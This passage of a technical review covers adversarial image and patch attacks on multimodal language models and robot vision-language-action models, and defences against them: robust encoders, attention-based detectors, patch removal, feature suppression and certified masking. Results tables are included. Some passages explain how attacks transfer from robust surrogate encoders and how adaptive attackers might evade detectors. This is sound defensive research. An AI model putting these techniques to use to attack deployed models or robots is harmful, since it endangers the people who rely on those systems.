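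In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) found much larger gains from an encoder trained with adversarial images from the start. Its developers otherwise trained it like CLIP, on web-scale image-text pairs. It doesn't share CLIP's embedding space, so the rest of LLaVA has to be trained to use it. The table gives average scores on clean images and under a white-box ensemble attack at 8/255.

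| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Answers, clean | Answers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 11.2 | 46.4 | 13.1 |
| Adversarially pretrained | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| The same, with LLaVA also trained on attacked images | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

The pretrained encoder is the same size as the original CLIP encoder, so extra parameters don't explain the difference. Malik and colleagues attribute it to large-scale adversarial training with both images and text. An encoder trained adversarially only on ImageNet did worse than FARE, but it was also smaller and had seen far less data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of text.

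Training LLaVA on attacked images helped only when its encoder was already robust. With the original CLIP encoder, the caption score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and performance under the ensemble attack stayed at zero. The language model evidently couldn't learn to compensate for badly damaged visual features. Updating the robust encoder during this training lowered the caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1.

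The attackers in these tests had full access to the defended models, which made the tests much harder than ones that reuse old adversarial images. But they attacked the written output, so the scores don't measure how well the encoders withstand attacks on their features.

### Robust encoders make better attacks

Mei and colleagues did attack the features of robust encoders, and found a side effect. They used the original CLIP, TeCoA and FARE encoders to make three sets of VEAttack images, then tested each set on several LVLMs. The table gives CIDEr scores on COCO, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 for the LLaVA-1.5-7B columns and 16/255 for the others.

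| Encoder used for the attack | LLaVA with CLIP | LLaVA with TeCoA | LLaVA with FARE | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl2 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 115.5 | 88.3 | 102.4 | 96.7 | 132.3 | 138.5 |
| CLIP | 3.7 | 92.2 | 100.4 | 55.2 | 124.9 | 131.2 |
| TeCoA | 22.1 | 25.3 | 25.1 | 11.0 | 96.4 | 102.7 |
| FARE | 38.7 | 54.5 | 48.6 | 8.9 | 88.0 | 101.4 |

Adversarial images made on the original CLIP hardly affect the two robust versions of LLaVA. Images made on the robust encoders FARE or TeCoA do much more damage to models with other encoders, such as MiniGPT-4. Publishing a robust encoder therefore protects the people who use it but also gives attackers a better surrogate for attacking other models.

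Mei and colleagues propose that a robust encoder ignores superficial pixel patterns, so the attacker has to disrupt the image's content more deeply, and these changes also affect other encoders. In their plots, attacks made on FARE move CLIP's patch tokens early and far, while attacks made on CLIP barely move FARE's. This fits their explanation, but it mostly shows the same transfer pattern in the features.

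An attack on the defended encoder isn't necessarily the strongest test of a defence, even at the same budget. In the table, LLaVA with FARE's encoder scores 48.6 under an attack made on that encoder, but 25.1 under an attack made on TeCoA.

### Detecting an attack with an irrelevant question

A detector tries to recognise attacked images so that the model can refuse to answer, rather than making the model itself robust. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *PIP*, ask InstructBLIP an unrelated yes-or-no question, such as "Is there a clock?", alongside the user's question. The detector ignores what the answer says and records the attention from the answer's first word to each of the 32 image tokens in each of 32 layers, keeping only the largest value among the attention heads. A linear classifier then uses these 1,024 numbers to label the image as clean or attacked.

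The classifier's training set contained 5,000 COCO photographs and attacked versions of them. These attacks targeted the written answer, with pixel changes limited to 8/255. On new photographs, the classifier caught 96.5% of such attacks. It also caught all the attacks on the vision encoder's features, although its training set contained none.

Clean images keep their normal answers unless the detector raises a false alarm, which happened for about 1% of clean images in the test with answer attacks and 10% in the test with encoder attacks. Zhang and colleagues attribute the higher rate to the unfamiliar type of attack. That can't fully explain it, because the type of attack doesn't change the clean images. The clean samples or the classifier must also have differed between the tests, or one of the figures is wrong.

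A 10% false alarm rate would be impractical where attacks are rare. With one attacked image for every 1,000 clean ones, there would be about 100 false alarms for each real attack. Asking three irrelevant questions and flagging an image only if at least two triggered alarms reduced the false alarm rate to about 1% on COCO while still catching every encoder attack. Each question requires another run of the model, though only suspicious images need all three.

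The detector is weaker against fainter perturbations. It caught 83% of answer attacks at 4/255 and 38% at 2/255, a budget at which VEAttack already ruins captions. Zhang and colleagues don't report results for encoder attacks at either budget. They tested the detector on images from an existing black-box attack on commercial chatbots, but not against an attacker who knew about it and could try to keep the attention pattern normal while changing the answer.

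### Removing the adversarial patch from the camera image

Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, use attention to find an adversarial patch and then cover it. Their method needs no training and leaves OpenVLA's parameters unchanged. It works in three steps:

1. It maps the parts of the image that keep attracting the vision encoder's attention. The arm and gripper also attract attention, so it uses the robot's known joint positions to discount them.
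2. It edits each suspicious region in up to nine ways, including grey fill, blur and reconstruction from the surrounding pixels, and runs OpenVLA on each version. An edit qualifies if it draws attention away from the region and a different type of edit leaves attention elsewhere much the same. Among those, the method favours large drops in attention and more certain actions.
3. It normally keeps the chosen edit for 20 control steps before testing again, and remembers recent choices.

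The table gives success rates in percent over the four LIBERO suites, based on 80 attempts without a square and 240 with each type of square.

| In the robot's view | No defence | RECLAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 68.8 | 67.5 |
| Grey square | 67.9 | 59.2 |
| UADA patch with its pixels shuffled | 69.6 | 61.3 |
| EDPA | 3.3 | 53.8 |
| UPA-RFAS | 0.0 | 54.6 |
| UADA | 0.0 | 52.9 |
| UPA | 8.8 | 38.3 |

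RECLAIM recovers about three-quarters of the success lost to EDPA, UPA-RFAS and UADA. Its success rate under EDPA is higher than the 34% that Xu and colleagues got with fine-tuning, but the two groups used different patch positions and numbers of attempts.

RECLAIM lowered the average success rate on clean images only slightly, though success on the Long suite fell from 50% to 30%. That is a difference of only four attempts out of 20, but success on Long also fell by 25 points with the grey square and with the shuffled patch, so the drop is probably real. With harmless squares, the average success rate fell by more than 8 points because RECLAIM sometimes edits parts of the image that the robot needs.

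With RECLAIM, the average decision takes 549 milliseconds instead of 265. Most steps take no longer than before, but each full search takes nearly six seconds. On a second robot model, NORA, RECLAIM raised the success rate under the UADA attack only from 37% to 40%, compared with 61% on clean images.

Zhu and colleagues used patches made in advance, so the attacker didn't adapt to RECLAIM. An attacker who knew about RECLAIM would want a patch that disrupts the robot without drawing much of the model's attention. This may be possible, since UPA-RFAS works almost as well without its attention loss, but patches made without that loss may still draw attention.

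### Suppressing the effect inside the model

In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) change the model's internal vectors rather than the image. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an internal vector as a combination of a few learned directions called features. They switch a UADA patch on and off during a task to find a feature that becomes active when the patch is visible. When a separate linear probe, similar to PIP's classifier, detects the patch, the method subtracts part of that feature from the vectors of all image and instruction tokens.

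They tested the method on the Long suite with a patch that appeared only 3 or 10 times per attempt. These are success rates in percent from 500 attempts:

| Condition | π0.5, no defence | π0.5, defended | SmolVLA, no defence | SmolVLA, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 54.4 | 54.6 | 41.4 | 36.6 |
| Patch appears 3 times | 46.8 | 49.2 | 18.6 | 19.6 |
| Patch appears 10 times | 26.0 | 32.4 | 6.2 | 7.6 |

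The best gain is 6.4 points, and the smaller gains could be due to chance. The probe caught more than 80% of the adversarial patch's appearances on π0.5 with under 1% false alarms, so detection isn't the main obstacle. The intervention subtracts the same vector from every token, so it can only undo a shift that all the tokens share, and damage that differs from one image patch to another remains.

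Suppressing the feature all the time lowered π0.5's clean success rate to 35.2%, so the model also uses that feature when it isn't under attack. Horiba and colleagues tested only UADA, not EDPA, and left unseen attacks to future work. Their attacker didn't adapt to the probe or the suppression.

### When removing the patch comes too late

Even a perfect run-time defence may fail if it acts too slowly, because the robot may already have knocked something over or moved into an unfamiliar position. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch Removal*, measured this by attacking OpenVLA-OFT with EDPA, removing the patch at different times and letting the robot continue with a clean view. They counted time from when the patch first clearly affected the robot's actions.

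Each chunk of eight actions takes OpenVLA-OFT 0.4 seconds. On the Long suite, the robot completed the task in 71% of attempts when the patch disappeared after one chunk, 65% after two and 36% after five. When a square of random noise was shown in the same place for five chunks instead, the robot recovered 96% of the time.

EDPA evidently pushes the robot into situations that are especially hard to recover from, an effect that the size of its errors alone doesn't explain. When Wu and colleagues replaced EDPA's action errors with random ones of the same size, the robot recovered in 90% of attempts after five chunks, and in 87% when the random errors always pointed in the same direction.

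The RECLAIM defence searches for patches every 20 steps, so a patch that comes into view just after a search could go untreated for 19 steps, slightly more than two of OpenVLA-OFT's action chunks.

Wu and colleagues also trained an add-on for OpenVLA-OFT on states the robot had reached under attack. The add-on receives the attacked image and learns to output the action the original model would output for a clean image. With the patch still in view, it raised the recovery rate on Long from 7.7% to 47.4% when it took over after one chunk, but it helped much less when it took over later. They tested it on new EDPA patches, but not on patches designed to defeat it.

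### Attackers who know the defence

Malik and colleagues found that adding random noise to each image before LLaVA processes it can protect the model, depending on how much the attacker knows. Under attack, the noise raised the performance of LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder from near zero to about the level of robust models. The cosine similarity between clean and attacked visual features rose from 0.53 to 0.71, and clean performance stayed largely intact. The noise still helped when the attacker knew about it and optimised the perturbation over many noisy copies, but not against a fully adaptive white-box attacker. They therefore recommend noise only as a practical defence against less informed attackers.

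In *CertVLA*, Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026) try to prove how far a defence holds instead of testing it with more attacks. They assume that the attacker can put any pixels in one region of each camera image, and that the region's maximum size is known. The defence uses a fixed set of masks, chosen so that for any such region, at least one mask covers it completely.

For each decision, the defence hides part of the image with one mask and records the robot's action. It then adds each of the other masks in turn and checks that the action stays nearly the same, allowing for the variation that the same masks cause on clean images. One of these added masks must cover the adversarial patch, so an action that passes every check is close to one that the patch couldn't have influenced. This holds even if the attacker knows every detail of the defence.

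The guarantee covers only decisions that pass the checks. An attacker may be able to make the checks fail, in which case the robot uses an action with no guarantee. A certified action is guaranteed only to be consistent with what the robot would do with parts of its view hidden, which may not be enough to complete the task. With K masks, a single decision can require more than K² runs of the model, although the defence drops a candidate as soon as it fails a check. The proof concerns only actions, so it applies whether the patch would have damaged the visual features, the image-text match or both.
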